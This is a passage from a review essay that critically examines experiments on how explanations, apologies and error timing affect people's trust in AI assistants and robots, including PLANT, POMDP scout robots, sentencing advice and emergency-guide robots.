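Even if the faster recovery is real, we can't be sure that the explanation caused it. The notice admitted the fault, named a cause and promised that the problem was solved, and the button led to further details. The comparison group got no message. A participant who believed the promise had good reason to raise her score, whatever she thought of the stated cause. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the team would have needed another group whose assistant failed and who then saw a message such as "There was a malfunction yesterday and we have fixed it". Without that group, the experiment can't show whether knowing the cause added anything, so it doesn't test Papagni and colleagues' better reason for preferring explanations to apologies.

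The stated cause, a language model malfunction, was also invented. There was no language model, and the researchers had selected the wrong passages on purpose. Participants could not have known this until the debriefing. So if the explanation did restore trust, a plausible but false account was enough to do it, which is the danger described in the previous section.

The false account did no harm in this experiment because its promise that the problem was solved was true. The researchers made sure that PLANT worked on days 5 to 7, so people who trusted it again were right to. If it had failed again on day 5, people who had read that the problem was solved might have studied the wrong passages with more confidence than people who had read nothing. An experiment in which the agent always recovers can't detect this harm, so any message that raises trust will look like a success. Zafari and colleagues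 also don't report how far people relied on the wrong passages on day 4, or whether they checked PLANT's selection more carefully afterwards.

A more basic limit for the question of timing is that people in the faulty condition had either both explanations, the general one from day 1 and the specific one after the fault, or neither. PLANT therefore covers only the "None" and "Both" rows of the four in the previous section's table of invented figures. The notice alone may explain the recovery, in which case people who had never seen the opening description would have recovered just as fast. Or the opening description may have helped people make sense of the notice. Two more faulty groups, one with each explanation alone, would have separated these possibilities. Later sections cover experiments that do vary when the explanation comes.

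The stakes were low too. A wrong answer cost 50 cents, so the fault could lose a participant at most €2.50 out of a possible €52.50, and anyone who wanted to be safe could read the full text. Zafari and colleagues suggest that the lack of risk may be one reason some participants were so tolerant. Mercedes-Benz funded the study, and the article draws lessons for automated vehicles, where an error can do much more harm. A passenger whose car had misjudged a junction might not be as trusting the next day, even after a notice that the software was fixed.

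### The rest of the week

The manuscript in Papagni's dissertation includes several results that the published article leaves out. The most useful comes from a different questionnaire, in which participants rated how capable, reliable, ethical and sincere PLANT was after the seventh quiz. The four groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of its competence (capable and reliable, p = 0.19) or its morality (ethical and sincere, p = 0.58). Both groups that used a faulty PLANT gave it an average of 4.04 out of 5 for reliability.

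After three more days of good recommendations, neither the fault nor the explanations had a clear lasting effect on trust. This fits the view that people's trust mostly follows performance. In this setting, the explanations at best sped up by a few days a recovery that would have happened anyway. PLANT's users had a financial reason to stay, but a faster recovery could matter a lot for an agent that people are free to abandon, because someone who stops using it after a bad day won't see it perform well later.

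The manuscript also reports study time, presumably in minutes. In the faulty group without explanations, the average fell from 24.4 on day 4 to 19.6 on day 7, while with explanations it stayed between 16 and 17. The team took the decline as a sign that people spend less time with an agent that doesn't explain its failures. But the group without explanations still studied longer on day 7. Since PLANT was supposed to save time, shorter sessions could equally mean that people had gone back to relying on it.

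The manuscript also divides participants by their attitude to risk. Among those who received explanations, trust rose after the fault by 14 points in risk-averse people (confidence interval about 1 to 27) and by 8 points in risk-tolerant people (about 0 to 16). Only the first rise was significant, and the manuscript concludes that explanations repair trust better in risk-averse people. This conclusion has the same flaw as the manuscript's main test of repair. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the difference between the two groups could be noise.

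### What participants said about the explanations

The team also held 18 interviews and a focus group. Both were voluntary and unpaid, so they probably attracted people who found PLANT more interesting than most participants did.

Some interviewees weren't much bothered by the fault. They saw PLANT as a machine, and thought that people and automated systems need to adjust to each other. Others had read the full text alongside PLANT's selection, particularly in the first few days, and relied on the selection more once they had seen that it was accurate. Checking the selection this way is a good way to arrive at warranted trust without an explanation from the agent, but it requires time and a task in which the person can check the answer.

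Several people wanted to know how PLANT was so accurate, whether or not it had malfunctioned. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people lose interest in explanations once an agent works well, although interviewers may prompt some of this curiosity by bringing up explanations. A few people doubted that an automated system could do the job at all, and humans were in fact doing it.

The explanations didn't satisfy everyone who read them. Participants in the focus group used the phrase "black box" and said they still didn't know how PLANT worked. They agreed that some users need technical detail and others need practical guidance. They also said they would take an explanation of a malfunction more seriously if it came from people or institutions they already considered reliable. This suggests that reputation still matters after the first meeting, and that the university's name may have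 both raised PLANT's initial scores and made participants take the notice more seriously.

Several participants said they would like explanations to be available even if they never opened them. Zafari and colleagues infer that the mere presence of explanations made PLANT seem more trustworthy. The interviews make this plausible, but the scores don't show it. The article doesn't compare people who opened the explanations with those who didn't, and access to explanations made no significant difference to trust while PLANT was accurate.

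If the inference is right, it has a benefit and a drawback for designers. Keeping explanations available takes none of users' attention, and it fits the part of the proposal that offers them on request between surprises. But users can't learn how well the agent works from an explanation they haven't read, and the maker of a bad agent can add a "More Information" button too. In Jacovi and Miller's sense, trust based on the button is unwarranted, unless makers who offer explanations also tend to build better agents.

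## Accuracy and explanation varied over many trials: scouting robots and sentencing advice

PLANT failed on one day in seven, so the Vienna group could compare a perfect week with a nearly perfect one, but not a good agent with a poor one. Researchers in Los Angeles and Eindhoven made that second comparison. Their participants made a series of similar decisions with an agent that was either accurate or unreliable throughout, and in most conditions an explanation came with every output. Explanations from the Los Angeles group's robots mattered when the robot was unreliable, but with the Eindhoven group's sentencing advice, the type of explanation mattered only when the advice was accurate. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the explanations served different purposes.

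### How a robot turned its calculations into sentences

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, had each participant search simulated towns with a robot scout over three missions of eight buildings each. At every building, the robot scanned for danger and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and about as long to take off. Participants who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart their search of the town. Once inside, participants found out whether the robot had been right.

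The robot chose its declarations with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot had a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that could detect gunmen and a microphone that could pick up suspicious conversations. The model combined their readings into a probability that the building was safe. It then estimated how each declaration would affect the teammate's health and the mission's length, and picked the one with the best expected result.

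Wang and colleagues wrote explanation templates that software filled in from the model. One gave the probability, as in "I am 67% confident about this assessment". Others gave the sensor readings, the chance of injury or a sensor's usual error rate. These explanations used the same numbers as the decision, so they were faithful in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense, unlike PLANT's invented malfunction.

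They could still be wrong if the model was wrong about the robot's own sensors. As an invented example, suppose the robot starts with a 30% chance of gunmen and assumes that its camera misses them one time in ten and never raises a false alarm. The camera detects nobody, but the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation. The robot expects that 80% of the time if there are gunmen and 10% of the time if there are none. Multiplying the probabilities gives

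gunmen: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024

no gunmen: 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.070

The robot's confidence that the building is safe is 0.070 / 0.094, or 74%. If the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation (20% likely with gunmen, 90% without), its confidence would have been 99%. If the camera is broken and never detects anyone, the robot's assumption about the camera is false, but the working microphone still lowers the robot's confidence when gunmen are inside. A teammate who puts on the gear whenever that confidence is low can avoid many of the robot's mistakes without knowing that the camera is broken.

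### What explanations did for a faulty robot

Half the participants worked with a robot that was always right, and the other half with one whose broken camera sometimes led it to declare a dangerous building safe. Some robots gave no explanation, and others reported two sensor readings (weapons and camera), all three readings, or their confidence. Each person had the same kind of robot and explanation for all three missions.

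The main analysis covers 202 people. A companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), covers 140 of them and leaves out the explanation with two readings. The averages below come from the two papers.

| Robot | Explanation | Trust (1–7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
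| Faulty | Two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Faulty | Three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | Three sensors | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |

Without explanations, the perfect robot scored about two points higher on trust than the faulty one. With confidence figures, the difference was 0.03. So how much accuracy affected trust depended on what the robot told people. The effect of explanations also depended on accuracy, since three sensor readings or a confidence figure raised trust in the faulty robot by almost two points but made no significant difference to trust in the perfect one, whose score had little room to rise.

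Trust in the robots with confidence figures seems at first to fail Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust, because people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one. They rated their trust in the faulty robot above 6 out of 7, although it was wrong in about one decision in six.

Their decisions look much better. A decision is correct if the person follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so we can work out roughly how often people did each. If F is the share of recommendations they followed, C the share of correct decisions and e the robot's error rate, then

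share of right recommendations followed = (F + C − e) / (2 × (1 − e))

share of wrong recommendations followed = (F − C + e) / (2 × e)

With e at one sixth, people given no explanation followed about 78% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. People given confidence figures followed about 96% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones. These are estimates, because people who died repeated some buildings and may have faced a different mix, but they suggest the confidence figures reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance. Someone who always followed the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time, which is better than people did without explanations but worse than they did with confidence figures.

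Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more when it explained itself because the explanations made it more useful. This seems reasonable, since a robot that is wrong one time in six is more useful if it indicates when it may be wrong. People rated the robot's ability in the questionnaire, and they may have counted the warnings as part of that ability.

The explanation with two sensor readings supports this interpretation, because it made people feel they understood the faulty robot better but didn't raise their trust or improve their decisions. Someone who had worked out that the camera was unreliable still couldn't tell which "safe" buildings contained gunmen, so they could only wear the gear everywhere. The microphone reading helped because it let people tell one building from another.

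A robot has to state its confidence about a particular building when it makes its recommendation for that building. One of the templates produced a general warning, "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time", which a robot could give once, before the first mission. None of the groups received this warning, and it would leave people with the same problem as the two readings. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an older experiment by Dzindolet's team, in which people received an explanation before the task. Wang and colleagues describe that explanation as more or less an excuse, and it raised trust in an unreliable aid without helping people judge when to trust it.

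### How far to believe the robot results

Wang and colleagues ran the study in two rounds, which weakens the comparison between no explanation and the useful explanations. The first round tested only no explanation and two explanations that gave sensor readings. When the sensor readings had little effect, the team added the other two explanations in a second round. People in the "none" and "confidence" rows of the table therefore mostly took part at different times, and random assignment doesn't rule out differences between the two sets of recruits.

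Dropout was also uneven, since all 18 people whom the main analysis excluded for incomplete data had been in groups with explanations. This would make the explanations look better than they were if the people who gave up were the ones who kept dying, but it probably doesn't explain the result. The smallest of the groups with a useful explanation kept 18 of its 25 people. If the other seven had failed every mission, the group would still have completed about two thirds of its missions, compared with 52% for people without explanations.

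The groups were too small to show that two conditions were equivalent. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between confidence figures and three sensor readings, but with fewer than 20 people in each faulty-robot group, they could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The evidence for the lack of an effect with the perfect robot is only slightly stronger.

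### From one mission to the next

The 2016 papers average trust over all three missions. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the data to see how trust and behaviour were related from one mission to the next. They used data from 105 people who had worked with a faulty robot. Three of the four group sizes match those the companion paper lists for the perfect robot, so one of the papers may have mislabelled its groups. However, the 2017 paper analyses the robot's mistakes, which a robot without errors couldn't have made.

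People who followed the robot at the first building of mission 2 had reported significantly more trust after mission 1 than those who did not, and the same was true between missions 2 and 3. This is some evidence that the questionnaire measured an attitude people acted on.

Wang and colleagues sorted people into four groups by whether they followed the robot when it was wrong and whether they followed its next, correct recommendation. People who ignored the wrong recommendation and followed the correct one reported the highest trust. The other three groups reported less trust and did not differ significantly from one another.

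This makes sense if people trust a robot whose mistakes they can spot. A simpler explanation is that people who ignored a false "safe" survived, so they rated the robot after a mission that had gone well. But survival can't be the whole explanation, because people who ignored both recommendations also survived the error and trusted the robot less.

The correlations with trust point the same way:

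| Correlation with trust after the mission | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the person followed the robot | −.01 | .24 | .28 |
| How often the person decided correctly | .26 | .35 | .54 |

By the third mission, people's own success was a much better indicator of their trust than their obedience was. An agent that estimates trust from behaviour, so that it can explain when trust seems low, should therefore not treat every rejected recommendation as a sign of distrust. But the 2017 paper doesn't break these patterns down by explanation or report average trust after each mission, so it can't show whether explanations affected how trust changed over time.

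A follow-up, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to that. It asked 61 students at a US military college to complete eight missions of 15 buildings each. In each mission, the robot was right about 12 buildings and wrong about three. Each student saw confidence figures in half of the missions.

Average trust was 5.07 out of 7 with confidence figures and 2.99 without. The gap was already there after the first mission (5.00 against 2.91), when students had not yet seen both kinds of robot, so it can't have come from comparing the two. Explanation still had a significant effect in the later missions. But students were told that each mission used a new robot, so the experiment shows that the effect recurred across robots but doesn't show whether it lasts in a long relationship with one.

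Explanations raised trust but lowered compliance. Students followed 89.3% of recommendations without confidence figures and 78.9% with them, while the share of their decisions that were correct rose from 69% to 85.1%. By the formulas above, they followed nearly every wrong recommendation when given no explanation and about a third when given one.

Students readily followed a robot they rated below 3, probably because the task forced them to rely on it whether they trusted it or not. They had no other hint about which buildings were risky, and they couldn't wear the gear everywhere. Putting it on and taking it off took 40 seconds, so doing that at all 15 buildings would have used up the whole ten minutes allowed for the mission.

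The confidence figures also had a drawback. When the robot gave its confidence, students felt they understood it better, but they were worse at naming its broken part after each mission. They scored 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.41 without explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that students with a confidence figure didn't need to think about where the recommendations came from. If the figure became unreliable, these students would have little else to judge the recommendations by.

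This experiment also roughly compares explaining every time with speaking up after an error. In half the missions, the robot admitted each mistake and promised to update its algorithms after the mission. When the robot gave no confidence figures, trust was higher with the admissions (3.13) than without them (2.86). When it did give confidence figures, trust was nearly the same either way (5.09 and 5.05). The interaction between admissions and confidence figures narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The robot didn't say what caused its mistakes, and no student worked with the same robot again to see whether it kept its promise. The results therefore show little about what a real explanation after an error could do, but they suggest that an admission without an explanation adds little when people already know how confident the robot was.

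### Sentencing advice

In the Eindhoven experiments, the advice was a number, so people could accept part of it. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) first reported the work, and *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) followed as a longer article with a replication. Participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases, first on their own and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came from either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy model, and the explanation was either human-like or abstract.

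All four groups therefore received explanations. The experiments can show whether one type works better than the other, but not whether either is better than none. This is an important difference from the robot studies, which readers could miss if they see only that "explanations" helped accurate models.

Accuracy had a clearer effect than the type of explanation, with people trusting and relying on the accurate model more. Over the 20 cases, trust in the accurate model rose significantly, and reliance didn't decline. The type of explanation made no general difference, but human-like explanations increased reliance when the model was accurate. The 2023 paper describes this as a boost to trust, while the 2024 article specifies that reliance rose.

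This pattern is good for warranted trust, because human-like explanations led people to use more of the good advice, with no sign that they increased use of the bad advice. One possible reason is that people had already made their own estimate and could see when the advice was far from any sensible sentence. But in the hiring experiment described in the first section, explanations kept people closer to inaccurate scores, so the pattern isn't a general rule.

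The robot results seem to show the opposite, since explanations helped only when the robot was faulty. People could use a confidence figure or a third sensor reading to decide which recommendations to doubt, which they don't need to do when the robot is always right. A human-like explanation of a jail term may instead make a good recommendation easier to accept. The comparison groups also differed, because the robot's explanations were compared with no explanation and the human-like ones with another explanation.

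Kahr's team also found that trust in earlier cases, both individually and added together, correlated with trust in later ones. Earlier trust was also related to later reliance, and earlier reliance to later trust. If a person's trust in case 3 influences her trust in case 15, an early explanation could have a lasting benefit. But some people may give high ratings throughout, which would produce a correlation between cases even if no experience carried over. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would have to give the explanation in some early cases and then withdraw it.

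Participants in these studies could only read the explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that Kahr and colleagues' work used fixed text, and that a conversation with an AI assistant is much richer. A conversation may tell people more about how competent the assistant is, but it also gives the assistant more ways to persuade them. Nobody yet knows how well people adjust to the assistant's advice over repeated conversations.

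### An early error and a late one

The same group then varied when an error occurred in a sequence. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing algorithmic advice that was good overall. Trust fell significantly whether the error came early or late, and it recovered quickly in both cases. Reliance fell significantly only after the early error, though this alone doesn't show that the two errors had different effects. Reliance also recovered.

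Kahr and colleagues think that people build up trust while a system performs well, and that this trust makes them more tolerant of its later errors. The beta model described earlier predicts something similar. The next section covers other experiments on the timing of errors.

This experiment varied when the error came but not whether an explanation followed it. People regained their trust after a few good recommendations. If that is typical of occasional errors, an explanation has only a few trials in which to make a difference. It could help more after an early error, when people also stopped using good advice.

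Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines these three studies with two that cover longer periods. In one, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks with an AI whose performance changed. In the other, Kahr interviewed logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

Across the five studies, trust and reliance changed in different ways over time. Some first experiences anchored people's behaviour, and they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance had changed. This gives some support for explaining early, before a habit forms, although an explanation that produced too much initial reliance could have the same anchoring effect. People who had become familiar with an AI also tolerated its errors better. According to the dissertation, the resulting recovery of trust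 may not always be appropriate. A planner who has received good plans from an AI for years is probably right to forgive an occasional error, but not the first signs of a lasting decline.

### Two studies with a weaker basis

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, seem to have found that explanation matters more than accuracy. They assigned each of 30 people an agent of high, medium or low accuracy to help them diagnose anomalies. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. People reported more trust and diagnosed better with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected how well they diagnosed and how confident they were, but had no significant effect on trust.

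The design explains much of that contrast. Explanation varied within each person, so the study had a good chance of detecting a moderate effect with 30 people. Accuracy varied between groups of about ten, and comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The finding on accuracy is therefore badly underpowered and gives no good reason to doubt the much larger effects of accuracy in the robot and sentencing experiments. The sample is also too small to show whether explanations helped more at one level of accuracy than another.

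In Bernardo and Seva's *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 103 people used an image classifier with explanations for three days. They rated its usefulness, their feelings about it, their trust in it and their reliance on it. Bernardo and Seva analysed the ratings with structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of links between measures, using a set of links the researchers specify in advance.

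The links from usefulness to trust and reliance weakened over the three days, as did the link from trust to reliance. The influence of people's emotions stayed about the same. The weakening would fit Papagni and colleagues' view that people need explanations less as they get used to an agent. But the study didn't switch explanations on and off, so the weakening could equally reflect familiarity with the classifier or boredom with the questionnaire. A sample of 103 is also small for a model that estimates several paths and how each changes over time.

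Bernardo and Seva conclude that designers of systems for longer use should prioritize the emotional side of explanations. That might keep trust high, but a pleasant explanation can accompany a wrong classification as easily as a right one. The robot experiments suggest that people make better decisions when explanations help them distinguish right classifications from wrong ones.

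## After an error, early or late, and when the explanation follows

Kahr and colleagues' results hint that an early error reduces reliance more than a late one, but other experiments have found late errors more damaging. If early errors generally do more damage, a designer who can show only a few explanations should save them for the agent's first mistakes. The designer also has to choose whether to explain straight after a mistake or wait until the person next has to decide whether to trust the agent. The best-known experiment on that choice found that waiting worked better, although it tested apologies and promises rather than explanations of the error.

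### Errors at the start and at the end

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels from a simulated classifier. Some played a military operator looking for threats, and others a moderator protecting children on social media. The classifier mislabelled the first image, the last one, a random one or none. Every mistake was a false alarm that a separate group of 117 people had rated as severe or minor. Participants learned the right answer after each image and rated their trust once, at the end.

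| Position of the error | Trust, severe error (1–5) | Trust, minor error (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Minor errors had almost no effect on trust, whenever they came. A severe error lowered trust, especially when it came last. One participant who saw the error first described how their opinion then changed: "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

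Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors do the most damage, particularly in the military setting, but their evidence that late errors do more damage than early ones is weak. They don't list the most relevant comparison, between a severe error at the end and a severe error at the start, among their significant results. Those two averages differ by 0.26 points. The two groups that saw no error differed by 0.14, although there was no error whose severity could vary. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no error, the interaction between severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also found significant differences in the military setting and none in the social media setting, but the test of whether the pattern differed between settings was far from significant (p = 0.58).

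A severe error clearly lowered trust, and it may have lowered it somewhat more when it came at the end. Freel and colleagues cite a robot experiment by Luebbers's team in which a failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than an earlier one. But they also cite Rossi's team, who found that severe robot errors did more harm at the beginning.

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, looked at early errors over a longer period. They asked 201 people to search for housing in three sessions, two days apart. In each search, only one of 12 houses met all the requirements, and finding it earned a £0.25 bonus. People could check the houses themselves or ask a simulated assistant for a suggestion. The assistant was either right or wrong for a whole session, and each person got one of the eight possible orders.

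Among people whose assistant was right in only one session, average trust was higher if that was the first session than if it was the last (p = 0.013). If the assistant was right in two sessions, the order made no significant difference. People who got bad advice in the first session and good advice in the next two trusted the assistant more after each good session.

Tolmeijer and colleagues take the first result as evidence that first impressions matter, but part of that result follows from how they averaged trust. A good first session can raise all three ratings if its effect lasts, whereas a good last session can raise only the third. The group with the good start would therefore have a higher average even if people gave every session equal weight.

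Their figures on behaviour are more revealing. Among people who got wrong suggestions in the second session, those whose first session had been accurate submitted about 27 of the 75 wrong houses they looked at, compared with 4 of 52 for those whose first session had been inaccurate (counts worked back from the reported percentages). A good first impression had made people over-rely on the assistant. This effect seems to have worn off by the third session, when people getting wrong advice for the first time submitted only about one wrong house in nine, perhaps because they had become better at checking.

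Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* that Nourani's team found a similar pattern. People who first saw an AI make correct predictions tended to over-rely on it later, while those who first saw incorrect predictions tended to ignore its suggestions. In earlier work by the same team, first impressions affected people with domain knowledge more than laypeople, who usually overestimated the AI.

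An early error can protect people from over-reliance, but it can also make them reject good advice. An explanation after the error would ideally tell them which kinds of output to keep checking, because one that only restored their trust would remove that protection.

### Why the studies disagree

Neither the severity of the errors nor the stakes explain the conflict. Rossi's team and Freel's both found their largest effects with severe errors, but one found them early in the interaction and the other late. The stakes were high in both cases, since Rossi's team studied an emergency and Freel's largest drop came in the military setting.

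A better candidate is when and how researchers measured trust. The beta model from the second section shows how much this can matter. Suppose the commuter takes 14 trips and the app fails on one, with the same invented values as before (α = 6, β = 2, each success worth 1 and each failure worth 4).

| Measure of trust | Failure on the first trip | Failure on the last trip |
|---|---|---|
| Drop straight after the failure | 0.25 | 0.14 |
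| Average over all 14 trips | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Level after the last trip | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A researcher who measured the drop in trust or its average would conclude that early errors are worse, while one who measured trust only at the end would find no difference. The beta model does not give recent events more weight. If people do, late errors will look worse in the final rating.

This fits several results. Freel and colleagues asked once, at the end, when some people had just seen the error and others had seen 13 correct labels since. Tolmeijer and colleagues averaged over sessions. They also cite an experiment in which Desai's team tracked trust in a robot in real time and found that early unreliability damaged trust more than later unreliability. Differences in measurement may not explain Rossi's result, and nobody has settled the question by analysing one experiment in all three ways.

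Neither Freel's team nor Tolmeijer's gave participants explanations, and Kahr's team didn't vary them in the experiment on error position. So these studies can show when trust needs support, but not whether an explanation would help. In the beta model, an explanation that halved the weight of the failure would raise trust by 0.10 after a failure on the first trip and by 0.07 after one on the last. An explanation after the early failure would also benefit all the person's later decisions.

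Late errors may be worth explaining too. An agent that makes an early error can regain trust by performing well on later trips, but after an error on the last trip, an explanation may be the only thing that can change the commuter's mind before she decides whether to open the app again.

How much the position of an error should matter depends on whether the agent's accuracy is changing. If accuracy is stable, one error in 14 is the same evidence wherever it occurs. If accuracy may be declining, a recent error deserves more weight, and it is sensible to trust the agent less after a late mistake. An explanation that the app's map has been out of date since Tuesday, for instance, could help people tell which case they are in. Freel and colleagues raise the possibility that a system could instead mislead people by placing its accurate outputs last, leaving them with more trust than its overall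 accuracy justifies.

### Apologising at once or at the next decision

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, compared two times for giving a repair message. In a computer simulation of an office, a robot guided participants to a meeting room, taking some there directly and others on a detour through another room. Participants then said whether the robot had done a good job. Next, a fire alarm went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about equally far away. The researchers counted how many people followed the robot.

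Of the people the robot had led directly, 71% followed it, compared with only 24% of those it had taken on a detour. The robot could try to regain the trust of the detour group with an apology or a promise, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency. The early apology was "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here", and the late one was nearly identical. The robot's promise was to be a better guide "next time" if made early, or "this time" if made late.

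In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) found that messages during the emergency significantly increased the share of people who followed the robot, while the same kinds of message on arrival did not. Overall, 79% of people followed the robot after late messages and 40% after early ones. Nayyar and Wagner also repeated the comparison and varied some of its conditions.

| Condition after the detour | Followed the robot, 2015 | Followed the robot, 2018 |
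|---|---|---|
| No message | 24% | not tested |
| Early message | 40% | 23% |
| Late message | 79% | 70% |
| Late message, shown for 5 seconds | not tested | 68% |
| Late message, shown for 3 seconds | not tested | 53% |
| Early message, shorter survey before the alarm | not tested | 33% |
| Late message, shorter survey before the alarm | not tested | 58% |
| Early message, no emergency | not tested | 42% |
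| Late message, no emergency | not tested | 50% |

Early messages may have had some effect in the first experiment. They raised the rate by about 16 points, although a test that pools the apology and the promise falls just short of significance. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the late apology was not significantly better than the early apology (p = 0.089). The replication strengthens the evidence that late messages work better.

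Both teams excluded people who couldn't say afterwards what the robot had told them, which could exaggerate the effect of late messages. In the replication, the late message stayed above the robot for as long as the robot was in view, so people who followed it had longer to read the message than people who turned towards the exit sign. The exclusions may therefore have removed more of those who didn't follow. Nayyar and Wagner excluded 234 people this way, about 45% of the valid responses. If everyone they excluded from the main late condition had not followed the robot, the share who followed in that condition would have been about 38% rather than 70%.

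Selection is less of a problem in the conditions with brief messages, because the message disappeared whatever the person did. The rate was still 68% when the message lasted five seconds and 53% when it lasted three, both significantly above the 23% for early messages. So selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Why waiting might help

Robinette and colleagues concede that they don't know why timing matters, but they suggest that late messages work because they concern a decision that is definitely happening. A promise to do better next time may seem empty if there might not be a next time. This explains the result for promises but not for apologies, because an apology for the detour is about the past whenever it is given.

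Nayyar and Wagner considered whether people forget the message and the mistake. With a shorter survey between the detour and the alarm, early messages worked a little better and late ones a little worse, as we would expect if both memories faded, but neither change was significant. The survey itself might also matter. After an early message, people still had to judge the robot's performance, and someone who has just written that it was a bad guide may be reluctant to follow it a minute later. A late message comes after that judgement and gives them a reason to revise it. An experiment without the survey could test this.

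The emergency made a clearer difference. Late messages beat early ones by 47 points in the emergency and by 8 points without it, a significant difference when calculated from the reported figures. Under time pressure, people may attend to only a few cues, including a message above the robot. It is therefore risky to generalise from this result to the commuter, who can ignore the app on Friday morning and look at a map.

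The robot never explained its detour. Robinette and colleagues did test a reason for the new recommendation, "This exit is closer", which the robot could give only during the emergency. This message raised the share of people who followed the robot significantly above the 24% who followed it without a message. In the first section's terms, it is a local explanation of the present output, and it seems to have been enough without any explanation of the earlier mistake.

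It was also not quite true, because the two exits were about equally far away. Nobody checked, and with 30 seconds left, trying would have been foolish. The messages gave people no real evidence that the robot had become a better guide, so the experiment shows how to make people follow a robot again but not how to restore warranted trust. As with PLANT, following the robot did no harm because the researchers had arranged a safe outcome.

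### Explaining on the spot

An explanation can also work when it comes during the disappointment. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people fought fires in a computer game with a robot that sometimes had to help them. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds. Half the participants read "I'm busy". The others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building, which was true, although no participant could see it.

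This violates expectations without being an error, much as Papagni and colleagues' imagined robot does when it avoids the burning stairs. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Moment | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Straight after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial fall in trust, but by the end trust had almost returned to its earlier level, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026). A researcher who measured trust only right after the refusal would have judged the explanation useless. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being turned down and assess the reason later. PLANT's users also regained trust faster with an explanation, but their assistant had failed rather than refused.

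A longer questionnaire gives less support, because scores fell by almost the same amount without the explanation (6.35 points out of 100) as with it (5.79). Webb and colleagues treat the first fall as real and the second as a sign of recovery because only the first was statistically significant, but that doesn't show a difference between the groups. The evidence for better recovery is therefore a single question put to two groups of 19. "I'm busy" is also a curt message to read during a building fire, so some of the explanation's advantage may come from politeness.

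The result contradicts Robinette's less than it might seem to. Webb's robot gave a good reason for what it was doing at that moment, and its later help was consistent with that reason. Robinette's robot apologised for the detour, but people had no chance to see whether it had improved before they had to rely on it for their safety. An immediate explanation may work best when people have time to check whether the robot's later behaviour is consistent with it.

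In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested immediate messages with a physical robot. Fifty-four people assembled six puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. After one failure it carried on in silence. After another it told the person that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked them to fix any problem. After the remaining failure it named the mistake, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, fixed the problem itself.

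When a failure left a piece missing or misplaced, trust was higher after either message than after silence. The specific message did not raise trust significantly more than the vague one, even though it came with a repair. After the robot froze and started again, the messages made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the problem was already over.

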